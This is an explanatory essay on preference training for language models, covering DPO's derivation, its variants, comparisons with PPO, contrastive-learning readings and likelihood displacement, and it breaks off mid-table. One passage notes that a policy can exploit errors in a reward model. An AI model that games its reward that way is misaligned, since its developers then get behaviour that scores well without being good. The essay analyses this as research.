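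In both methods, "better" meant closer to a human-written text. In 2023, SLiC-HF replaced this measure with human preferences, and *RRHF*, from researchers at Alibaba, ranked responses by human judgement or a reward model's scores. RRHF's loss has no margin. A pair adds to the loss only if the worse response has a higher average log-probability per token than the better one, and the amount added is the difference. An imitation term on the best response maintains the quality of the policy's text. These methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without reinforcement learning, but they score each response by its probability under the policy alone, without adjusting for its probability under the reference model.

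## Direct preference optimization, 2023 to today

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) score a response by how much its probability under the policy has changed since training began. Scoring by probability alone would put a good answer in unusual words far behind a bad answer in common ones. They derived their score from the RLHF objective, and it lets developers train without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

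### The best policy for a given reward

The third stage of RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

which is the average of the penalised reward that PPO uses, r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. Because r is the same as β log e^(r/β), this equals

J(π) = −β · average of log [ π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)) ].

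The denominator would be a probability distribution over responses if it summed to one. Let Z(x) be its actual sum over all responses, and define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) depends only on the reference model and the reward, so training the policy cannot change it. The KL divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work.

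The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The table shows this calculation for three possible answers with β = 0.1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^(r/β) | Best policy | β × log-ratio to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.103 |
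| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.003 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.097 |

The fourth column sums to Z(x), which is 2.79. Answer C goes from least likely to most likely. With β = 1, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is ten times as large, and the best policy would barely differ from that model, with probabilities of 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

### Reading the reward off the policy

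Z(x) sums over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Rafailov and colleagues therefore used the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x).

The last column of the table gives the first term of the reward. Adding β log Z(x), which is 0.103 here, recovers the rewards 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) cancels from that difference because it is the same for all responses to one prompt. For example, the reward of C minus the reward of B is 0.097 − (−0.003) = 0.1.

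DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π* and adjusts it until the observed human choices are as probable as possible. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] ).

This is the reward model's loss with β times the log-ratio as the reward, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They prove that if the reference model gives every response some probability, any reward function has exactly one counterpart of this form, differing only by a constant for each prompt. Since such constants affect neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, the substitution doesn't limit which preferences the model can express. The same cancellation works for the Plackett–Luce model, so DPO can also learn from full rankings, though Lambert notes that developers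 rarely use that version.

### What one update does

Write r̂(y) for the implicit reward. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

∇L = −β · σ( r̂(y_r) − r̂(y_c) ) · [ ∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x) ].

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(…) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has much the higher implicit reward, that is, when the model has the pair badly in the wrong order, and it fades as the order improves. The factor β scales the whole update. (Anyone who checks this against the paper should use its main text. The appendix prints the two rewards inside σ in the opposite order, which would give the most weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. Lambert's derivation agrees with the main text.)

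Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then makes the chosen response 7.4 times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47. The weight is σ(−0.5), or 0.38, and multiplying it by β gives a gradient of magnitude 0.038 on each log-probability. If the log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.97 and the weight 0.62. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5.

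Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weight, a simpler method that raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one could make the model produce degenerate text. A likely reason is that training then keeps lowering the rejected response's probability just as strongly, however improbable the response has become.

A policy can have a low DPO loss and still favour the rejected response over the chosen one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50. If the policy's log-ratios to the reference model are +2 and −3, its log-probabilities are −58 and −53. The rejected response is still 148 times as likely as the chosen one, but the pair counts as correctly ordered because the loss depends only on the log-ratios.

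The developer computes the log-probability of each response under both the model being trained and the reference model, then applies the DPO formula. The reference model never changes, so the developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues began with a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier was used to label the more positive of two continuations. In 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference model. It even beat PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both methods have the same objective, so this was evidence that DPO optimised it better.

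For summaries of Reddit posts, the DPO researchers trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. PPO's results got much worse when the researchers made the choice of words more random, while DPO's held up better. Fine-tuning on the chosen summaries alone brought no significant improvement. When people compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

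GPT-4 was a reasonable judge of these summaries. It agreed with people on 67% of the comparisons between DPO and PPO, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%). It favoured longer and more repetitive summaries unless it was also asked which one was more concise.

The dialogue experiment provides less evidence about how DPO compares with PPO. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, DPO was the only computationally efficient method tested whose answers beat the answers people had preferred in the data. It did about as well as drawing 128 answers and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. But the researchers had no strong PPO model to compare it with, because the public one they tried did no better than the base model. All the models were small by later standards, so it remained unclear how DPO would behave at larger scale.

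Developers took some months to adopt DPO. Lambert writes that they first had to find suitable data and surprisingly low learning rates, and that widespread adoption began with Zephyr-β in October 2023.

### Five variants

Each of the main variants changes the score, the loss or both. In the table, ρ(y) is the log-ratio log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], |y| is the number of tokens in y, and s_c and s_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.

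| Method | Score s of a response | Loss | What it drops from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β ρ(y) | −log σ(s_c − s_r) | – |
| IPO | ρ(y) | (s_c − s_r − 1/(2β))² | The Bradley–Terry step from preferences to rewards |
| KTO | β ρ(y) | 1 − σ(s − z) if good, 1 − σ(z − s) if bad, with a weight for each | Pairs |
| ORPO | log [p/(1 − p)], where p is the geometric mean of the token probabilities | Imitation loss on y_c − λ log σ(s_c − s_r) | The reference model and the separate imitation stage |
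| SimPO | (β/\|y\|) log π(y \| x) | −log σ(s_c − s_r − γ) | The reference model and the sum over tokens |
| CPO | β log π(y \| x) | −log σ(s_c − s_r) − log π(y_c \| x) | The reference model |

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, addresses a weakness in how DPO handles unanimous preferences. If 90% of people prefer one response, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or 2.2. With β = 0.1, this is a gap of 22 between the log-ratios. If everyone prefers it, the best gap is infinite for any β, and β no longer holds the policy near the reference model. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks unanimous. IPO maximises the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed 1, rather than a reward that can grow without limit, so its loss has a finite target. With β =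 0.1, the target gap is 5, the same as in the worked example above, and going beyond it raises the loss. Raheja and Pochhi give the formula with a different scaling, which puts the target at 1/β. A simpler remedy, conservative DPO, keeps the logistic loss but assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong, as Christiano and colleagues did for their robots.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) needs only a good-or-bad judgement of each response, such as a chatbot user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Because responses aren't paired, the loss measures each one against a baseline z, which is β times an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. KTO is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. The loss allows for this by weighting good and bad responses separately.

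The other three score a response without a reference model. This saves memory and avoids a problem that Raheja and Pochhi point out, that the log-ratio is unreliable for responses that are very unlikely under the reference model. But these methods don't adjust for a response's starting probability, as DPO does. At the start of training, they would all score the chosen response, at −60, far below the rejected one, at −50, unless a difference in length changed the order.

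Hong and colleagues, who measured how imitation also raises the probability of rejected responses, proposed ORPO. It adds a penalty on the odds of the rejected response to ordinary fine-tuning, which combines fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. SimPO requires a margin γ between the preferred and rejected responses and, like RRHF, averages log-probabilities over tokens. The averaging is meant to curb long-windedness. Under DPO, a policy that raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 gains 2 on a response of 100 tokens and 8 on one of 400, whereas the average gain is 0.02 for both. Haoran Xu and colleagues (2024) developed contrastive preference optimization (CPO) for machine translation. They replaced the reference model with a uniform distribution, which cancels within a pair, and added an imitation term to keep the policy close to good translations. CPO is very similar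 to SLiC-HF apart from the shape of the loss. SimPO has neither a reference model nor an imitation term, and Lambert warns that it and ORPO are more sensitive to the learning rate.

All five assume that one policy should suit everybody. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative, EM-DPO, which estimates the types of preference among the labelers and learns a policy for each. A companion method then picks the policy that minimizes the worst-off group's regret.

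Lambert's judgement on the whole list is that the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### DPO against reinforcement learning

Later comparisons mostly reversed the result of the first experiments. In 2024, Hamish Ivison and colleagues trained models on the same preference data with DPO and PPO, and PPO scored higher by up to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains. Better preference data had a larger effect, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. Lambert, reviewing several such studies, puts DPO "a hair behind" PPO. PPO has many settings and is easy to run badly, which may partly explain its weak results in 2023.

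DPO and PPO have the same objective, and they would produce the same policy given unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. With a finite dataset they differ, because DPO trains only on the responses in its preference pairs, while PPO keeps generating new responses from the current policy and training on them.

The earlier reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose C is a bad answer and the data contain only the preference for A over B. One policy assigns probabilities of 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2, and another assigns 0.09, 0.01 and 0.9. Both make A nine times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss, 0.61 at β = 0.1, but the second policy gives the bad answer 90% of the time. It also makes the chosen answer A less likely than it was under the reference model, a failure known as likelihood displacement. The second policy's KL divergence from the reference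 model is 1.17, compared with 0.16 for the first, but the DPO loss contains no term that measures this. Which policy training reaches depends on how the network generalises.

PPO would constantly generate C and score it with the reward model. The reward model might misjudge C because it learned from the same pairs, but the KL penalty would still penalize the policy's drift from the reference model. More generally, Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL limit only at the ideal solution and does not restrain the policy before it gets there.

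Yuda Song and colleagues proved a formal version of this in 2024, which Raheja and Pochhi summarise in terms of coverage. Let μ be the distribution that the responses in the data came from. The data have global coverage if, for every policy π, the average of π(y | x)/μ(y | x) over that policy's responses stays below some fixed number. A policy that often writes text the data never contain breaks this condition. Methods like DPO and IPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data have global coverage. Online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, which means the bound has to hold only for the best policy. This is much easier to satisfy, because the best policy rarely gives answers like C.

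The theorem concerns guarantees, so DPO may still succeed on a given dataset. But it does suggest repairs, such as Song and colleagues' HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. In the example, this penalty would distinguish the two policies without a reward model. Online and iterative versions of DPO go further by collecting preferences between new responses from the current policy and training on those pairs. Part of PPO's advantage may therefore come from on-policy data rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

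In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarization, the policy could exploit errors in a separate reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward is learned from the same kind of limited comparisons and can be just as wrong.

### Who uses DPO now

Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B among the well-known models trained with DPO or a variant. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a more recent example, a family of Arabic and English models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the companies Cerebras and Inception. The developers assembled over 200,000 preference pairs covering general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and following instructions. They took prompts from public preference collections, rewrote them and had their own model answer them. A stronger model then criticised each answer and supplied a preferred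 one. After trying several settings, the developers chose β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. They report better instruction-following in both languages.

*Jais 2* also lists Qwen 3, Llama 4, Phi-4 and two other Arabic models, Allam and Fanar, as users of DPO. Meta did describe a light round of DPO after reinforcement learning for Llama 4, and Microsoft described two rounds for Phi-4, but the claim appears to be wrong for Qwen 3. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages for the largest models, none of them DPO: imitation of long worked solutions, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, further fine-tuning to combine answers with and without visible reasoning, and general reinforcement learning. The smaller models learn from the larger ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives the same sequence. The previous generation,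 Qwen2.5, did have a DPO stage, which may be the source of the mistake.

Developers who still use DPO often make it a middle stage of training. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, open models from the Allen Institute for AI, go through imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Olmo 3's DPO data include 125,000 pairs based on the delta learning idea of Geng and colleagues. A large Qwen3 model wrote the chosen responses in these pairs, and a very small one wrote the rejected responses. *WildTrace* (2026) treats the same three methods as the typical parts of training after pretraining. *Limite 1B* (November 2026), a report on a small model, describes a single pass of DPO after the model has learned from a larger one and before reinforcement learning. The model's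 developers average the implicit reward over tokens, which combines DPO's reference model with SimPO's correction for length.

OpenAI also offers DPO as a service, so customers can apply it to models whose weights they can't access. For *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), researchers used the service to train GPT-4.1 mini towards one side of a range of opinions, with 438 preference pairs for each target.

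Lambert expects the balance to shift towards reinforcement learning. Developers of reasoning models already have to build and maintain the systems for it, so DPO's simplicity is less of an advantage to them.

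## How far preference training is contrastive learning

DPO's loss is InfoNCE with one positive, one negative and the implicit reward as the score. The match could be a coincidence, since Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from the Bradley–Terry model and the RLHF objective. Several groups have since tried to derive preference training from contrastive learning.

### DPO as a case of InfoNCE

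*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from the guessing task behind InfoNCE. The task is to find the one response drawn from the best policy π* after it has been shuffled with K − 1 responses to the same prompt drawn from the reference model. As before, the correct probability that a candidate came from π* is its density ratio divided by the sum of all the candidates' ratios.

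| | InfoNCE | Preference version |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Context c | Prompt x |
| Source of the positive | p(x \| c) | Best policy π*(y \| x) |
| Source of the negatives | p(x) | Reference model π_ref(y \| x) |
| Best score | log [p(x \| c) / p(x)] + a constant for each c | log [π*(y \| x) / π_ref(y \| x)] + a constant for each x |

Write α for the strength of the KL penalty that defines π*. The ratio π*/π_ref is then e^(r/α)/Z(x). Z(x) is the same for all candidates and cancels, so the probability that response i came from π* is

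q_i = e^(r_i/α) / (e^(r_1/α) + … + e^(r_K/α)).

Nobody can sample from π*. Chen and colleagues therefore take all K responses from the reference model and use the probabilities q_i as soft labels. Their loss, InfoNCA, is

L = −Σ q_i · log [ e^(r̂_i) / (e^(r̂_1) + … + e^(r̂_K)) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model. If three responses have ratings of 8, 7 and 6 and α is 1, the labels are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At α = 0.1, the best response gets more than 0.999. As α approaches zero, its label becomes 1 and the others become 0. With two responses, this leaves −log σ(r̂_c − r̂_r), which is the DPO loss.

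The soft labels also explain why DPO has trouble with unanimous preferences. With ratings of 8 and 7 and α = 1, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1. The best difference grows as α shrinks and becomes infinite as α approaches 0, the limit that gives DPO.

The derivation is sound, but DPO is a limit of the practical loss, not the exact one. The exact loss weights a response by e^(r/α)/Z(x), where Z(x) is an average over everything the reference model might write. As α approaches zero, that weight vanishes for every response except the best possible one, so the model would learn nothing from a pair of ordinary responses. Chen and colleagues get DPO as a limit because they estimate Z(x) from the K responses at hand. The theory also gives β = 1, and other values act like an inverse temperature.

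Tests of InfoNCA used UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses that GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 7.63 out of 10 on the chat benchmark MT-bench after InfoNCA and 7.34 after DPO, which used only the top response and a random other one. Using four responses per prompt instead of two helped only a little. DPO on the best response paired with each of the other three won 58% of direct comparisons with ordinary DPO, slightly more than InfoNCA's 57%, but scored only 7.22 on MT-bench.

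### Relative and absolute scores

InfoNCA compares responses only with one another. Chen and colleagues' second loss, NCA, follows noise-contrastive estimation instead. It takes one response at a time and estimates whether it came from π* or from the reference model. For a chosen and a rejected response, the loss is

L = −log σ(r̂_c) − ½ log σ(−r̂_c) − ½ log σ(−r̂_r).

The first term raises the implicit reward of the chosen response, and the other two lower the rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses. The opposing effects on the chosen response balance when its reward r̂_c is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, the policy then makes that response twice as likely as the reference model does.

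Suppose one policy gives the chosen and rejected responses implicit rewards of 1 and −1, and another gives them −1 and −3. The difference is 2 in both cases, so both policies have a DPO loss of 0.13. The NCA loss is 1.13 for the first policy and 1.49 for the second, which makes even the chosen response less likely than it was before training.

On UltraInteract, a dataset of preference pairs for reasoning tasks, this difference seemed to matter a lot. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5 on eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics before preference training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. A larger Mistral model averaged 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. Chen and colleagues suspect that DPO did badly because it made the chosen responses, which were often correct solutions, less likely.

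### Comparing stretches of behaviour

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives a contrastive loss from the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which people compare clips of an agent's behavior by how good its decisions are. They prefer the clip whose actions have the higher total advantage. An action's advantage is its regret with the sign reversed, so it is zero for a best action and negative for a worse one.

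Hejna and colleagues use a form of reinforcement learning that rewards some randomness as well as success. There the advantage of action a in state s under the best policy equals η log π*(a | s), where η is the weight on randomness. They put the policy in training in the place of π*, which gives

L = −log σ( η Σ γᵗ log π(a_t⁺ | s_t⁺) − η Σ γᵗ log π(a_t⁻ | s_t⁻) ).

The sums run over the steps t of the preferred clip and the other clip, and a discount γ below 1 gives later steps less weight. Suppose γ = 1, η = 0.1 and each clip has two steps. If the policy gives the preferred clip's actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other clip's actions 0.1 and 0.2, the sums of logarithms are −0.33 and −3.91 and the loss is 0.53.

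Hejna and colleagues call this a case of noise-contrastive estimation. Because the loss compares the clips only with each other, it is more exactly InfoNCE with one negative. They also derive the full InfoNCE loss for rankings, and they obtain DPO as the special case in which each clip is a single step and both start in the same state. In general, the two clips may start in different states, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, which fixes the level of the advantages. DPO could not compare responses to different prompts this way, because Z(x) would no longer cancel.

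With limited data, the policy can still shift probability to actions that no clip contains. Hejna and colleagues counter this by multiplying the rejected clip's sum by a number λ below 1. Suppose one policy gives the preferred and rejected clips sums of −1 and −3, and another gives them −11 and −13. Without λ, the difference is 2 for both policies. With λ = 0.5, the differences become 0.5 and −4.5, so the loss favours the first policy, which gives the recorded actions higher probability.

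The main tests of contrastive preference learning were six simulated robot-arm tasks. The comparison method first learned a reward function, then applied reinforcement learning to the same recorded data. With one comparison for every two clips, contrastive preference learning did better in five of the six tasks when the robot received exact positions. With camera images, the two methods performed about equally, but the contrastive method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and had less than a quarter of the parameters. More comparisons per clip improved its results in all tasks but one, much as informative negatives help in representation learning.

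In those tests, a fully trained agent rather than a person made the comparisons, and it chose according to regret, as the method assumes people do. Results varied more with 100 or 500 real human preferences. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, the method scored 109 and the two-stage method scored 89, but on one set of a walking robot, the method scored 48 and the two-stage method scored 72. Hejna and colleagues think the person who labelled the walking clips followed fixed rules rather than regret.

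### The mutual information account

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, make the broadest claim, that both RLHF and DPO are contrastive learning because both maximise a bound on mutual information. The machine learning conference ICML lists the paper for 2026 as *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Treat the chosen responses as samples from a distribution π_chosen and the rejected ones as samples from π_rejected. Both are versions of the reference model, reweighted by reward.
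2. Aim to maximise the mutual information between the policy and π_chosen, and to minimise it between the policy and π_rejected.
3. Replace the mutual information with the Donsker–Varadhan lower bound. For any scoring function T, called the critic, the mutual information is at least the average of T over true pairs minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over independent pairs.
4. Add rejected responses to the second average. It can only grow, so the bound becomes looser but still holds.
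5. Estimate the result from one chosen and one rejected response, which gives log σ(T_c − T_r). With the reward model as T, maximising this is ordinary reward learning.
6. Let T be the logarithm of the ratio of the policy to π_chosen or π_rejected, then put the reference model in the place of both. The result is the DPO loss.

Step 2 is incomplete because mutual information requires a joint distribution, which Lv and colleagues name but do not construct. If two models answer a given prompt independently, their answers share no information once the prompt is fixed.

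Step 6 is the weakest. The first version makes the replacement without an argument, and a longer version of *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* adds one. Let π_chosen be π_ref · e^(κr)/Z(x), where κ sets how strongly reward counts, and define the reward from the policy as DPO does, r = β(log [π/π_ref] + log Z(x)). Substituting the second formula into the first gives

log [π / π_chosen] = (1 − κβ) · (log [π / π_ref] + log Z(x)).

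The two log-ratios are therefore proportional, apart from a constant for each prompt. But the factor 1 − κβ is zero when κ = 1/β (κ = 10 for β = 0.1), the natural case in which π_chosen is the best policy under the RLHF objective. The critic is then zero for every response, so there is nothing to train. When κ is larger than 1/β, the factor is negative, and maximising the expression would favour the rejected response.

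The definition also makes π_chosen change with the policy, although the chosen responses come from a fixed dataset. InfoNCA avoids both problems because its score approximates log [π*/π_ref], with the good distribution in the numerator and the general one in the denominator, as in InfoNCE. The account again shows that reward learning and DPO have a contrastive form, but it does not establish that DPO maximises information between the policy and good answers.

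### Responses with almost no probability

Lv and colleagues also use the bound to explain why RLHF may fail to teach a model anything its starting version could not do. According to a theorem in the longer version, if the reference model gives a response zero probability, the gradient of the bound has no component that would make the response more likely. A second theorem limits that component to 2L times the response's probability under the policy, where L measures how sharply the critic's output changes with log-probability. At a probability of one in a million and L = 1, the limit is 0.000002.

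The second theorem is meant to cover real language models, which give every response some probability. But its proof assumes that the reference model's probability is exactly zero, so it does not apply to them.

A simpler reason to expect the effect in reinforcement learning is that a policy producing the right answer once in a million attempts will hardly ever receive a reward for it. In DPO, by contrast, the dataset supplies the chosen response. With β = 0.1, the gradient of the loss with respect to that response's log-probability has magnitude 0.05 at the start of training, however unlikely the response is.

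### One loss, three derivations

The proposed remedy, mutual information optimisation (MIO), replaces the Donsker–Varadhan bound with an estimator based on another measure of difference between distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Its gradients vary less when there are few negatives. For one pair, the loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−r̂_c)) + ½ log(1 + e^(r̂_c)) + ½ log(1 + e^(r̂_r)).

Since −log σ(z) equals log(1 + e^(−z)), the MIO loss is identical to the NCA loss, term by term. The longer version of the paper nevertheless compares them as different methods and reports that MIO does better, for example 40.2% against 37.7% on the school mathematics test GSM8K with a Mistral model. The gap probably comes from the β settings, which were searched from 5 to 10 for MIO and from 0.01 to 0.15 for NCA.

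MIO ranked first among the compared methods on all eight tests with a Qwen model, seven with Llama 3 and five with Mistral. Every model scored below 0.3% on one of these tests, so ranking first on it means little. In the same experiments, when Lv and colleagues trained the Mistral model on UltraFeedback, NCA beat DPO on four tests and lost on four. NCA's large advantage on reasoning may thus depend on training data in which the chosen responses are correct solutions.

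A third route to the formula begins with the objection that real preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, assume only that a share a of the reference model's responses is good and the rest is bad:

π_ref = a · p_good + (1 − a) · p_bad.

An earlier method, direct density ratio optimization, estimated p_bad/p_good. This ratio is infinite for a response that occurs only among the bad ones, and training was unstable. Takahashi and colleagues instead estimate p_good/π_ref, which cannot exceed 1/a, where a is the fraction of responses that are good. If ρ is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, the loss is (1 + a) log(1 + e^ρ) − ρ for a good response and (1 − a) log(1 + e^ρ) for a bad one. When half the responses are good, this is again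 the NCA loss, with β = 1.

The policy provably approaches p_good as the amount of data grows, if the network is flexible enough to represent it. The method therefore trains the policy to produce good responses in their natural proportions, whereas RLHF trains it to produce the responses with the highest reward. The proof also assumes that every prompt has the same share of good responses, which is unlikely when some questions are much harder than others.

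The responses need not come in pairs, although comparing two answers to the same prompt evidently helps some models. On a dataset with either a good or a bad response to each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 17.3% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 15.7% for the earlier density-ratio method and 9.3% for KTO. On paired data, the new method did slightly better than DPO with two Llama models, although it ignored the pairing. DPO did better with two small Qwen models, scoring 12.4% with the larger one, compared with 8.8% for the new method.

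### Information about the label

Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, apply mutual information to a more natural pair of variables, a response and its label as chosen or rejected, given the prompt. The dataset supplies their joint distribution. A label with two values carries at most log 2, or one bit, so the InfoNCE ceiling of log 2 with two candidates is high enough. They obtain DPO by using the implicit reward as the critic.

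The InfoNCE bound on mutual information requires negatives drawn independently from responses in general. A rejected response is in the data because someone judged it worse than the chosen one, so it is not an independent draw. Tschannen and colleagues proved for representation learning that, without independence, InfoNCE is in general no longer a bound on mutual information. Deriving the loss from a guessing task is therefore better justified than interpreting it as a measure of information.

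Xiao and colleagues then switch to a different bound, which gives the InfoPO loss

L = −log π(y_c | x) + π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x).

The first term trains the model to imitate the chosen response. The second makes the rejected response less likely, with a strength equal to its ratio, which starts at 1 and falls to 0.05 once the response is a twentieth as likely as before. A Llama 3 model reached 49.1% on GSM8K with InfoPO and 38.7% with DPO. Most of this gain seems to come from imitation, since CPO and SLiC, which also include an imitation term, reached 46.9% and 48.8%. InfoPO's advantage over these two was clearer in general conversation, where it won 26.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, while CPO won 8.1% and SLiC won 13.7%.

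### What does not carry over

SimCLR's negatives are photographs that nobody has judged, whereas a rejected response is a negative only because it was rated worse than another answer to the same prompt, so it may still be good. In the usual UltraFeedback pairs, the rejected response is picked at random from the three that GPT-4 did not rate highest, so a third of the time it is the second best of four. False negatives are also harder to define in preference data. Treating two photographs of golden retrievers as a negative pair is clearly a mistake, but when two people disagree about which answer is better, there may be no correct label.

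A language model would learn little from rejecting random negatives, although they are easy to obtain, because answers to unrelated prompts are already very improbable. Someone therefore has to write and judge each rejected response, and most datasets have only one per prompt.

The scores also behave differently, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, while an embedding network's scores have no such constraint. Suppose answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and people prefer A to B. If the network has a separate raw score for each answer, a DPO step raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. If A's and B's scores each change by 0.5, the probabilities become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so C becomes more likely although nobody judged it. If A had started at 0.6 and B at 0.1, the same step would have lowered C to 0.22.

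Because of this constraint, a language model does not need negatives to prevent collapse, so they serve mainly to show which differences between answers matter. DPO can always reduce its loss by making a rejected response less likely, because a log-ratio has no lower limit. Cosine similarities, by contrast, lie between −1 and 1, so at a temperature of 0.1 two scores can differ by at most 20.

Finally, contrastive representation learning produces embeddings, which a search engine or classifier applies to items that already exist, whereas preference training produces a language model that writes its own text. If an embedding network gives a meaningless pattern of pixels a high score, this does no harm unless someone submits the pattern. But if preference training accidentally gives high probability to a kind of text that was in no pair, the model will write that text. Preference training therefore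 needs some way to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, while SimCLR can start from random weights and move as far as the loss takes it.

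## Why the preferred answer can become less likely

The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.60, the rejected one 0.30 and all other responses together 0.10. After training, the policy gives them 0.40, 0.01 and 0.59. The logarithm of the chosen-to-rejected ratio has risen from 0.69 to 3.69, and at β = 0.1 the loss has fallen by a fifth. But the probability of the chosen response has fallen by a third, and the model now usually gives a response that was not part of the comparison.

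Several groups noticed such falls in 2024. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named them likelihood displacement. By their definition, it has occurred if both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses have fallen over training. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

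### One prompt, one word

Earlier researchers attributed the fall in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, large datasets, long responses or the fine-tuning stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues therefore tested a minimal case. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned models to answer with one word, and then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of words. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

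| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Similar words that gained | Other words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No, after a space | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | – |
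| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

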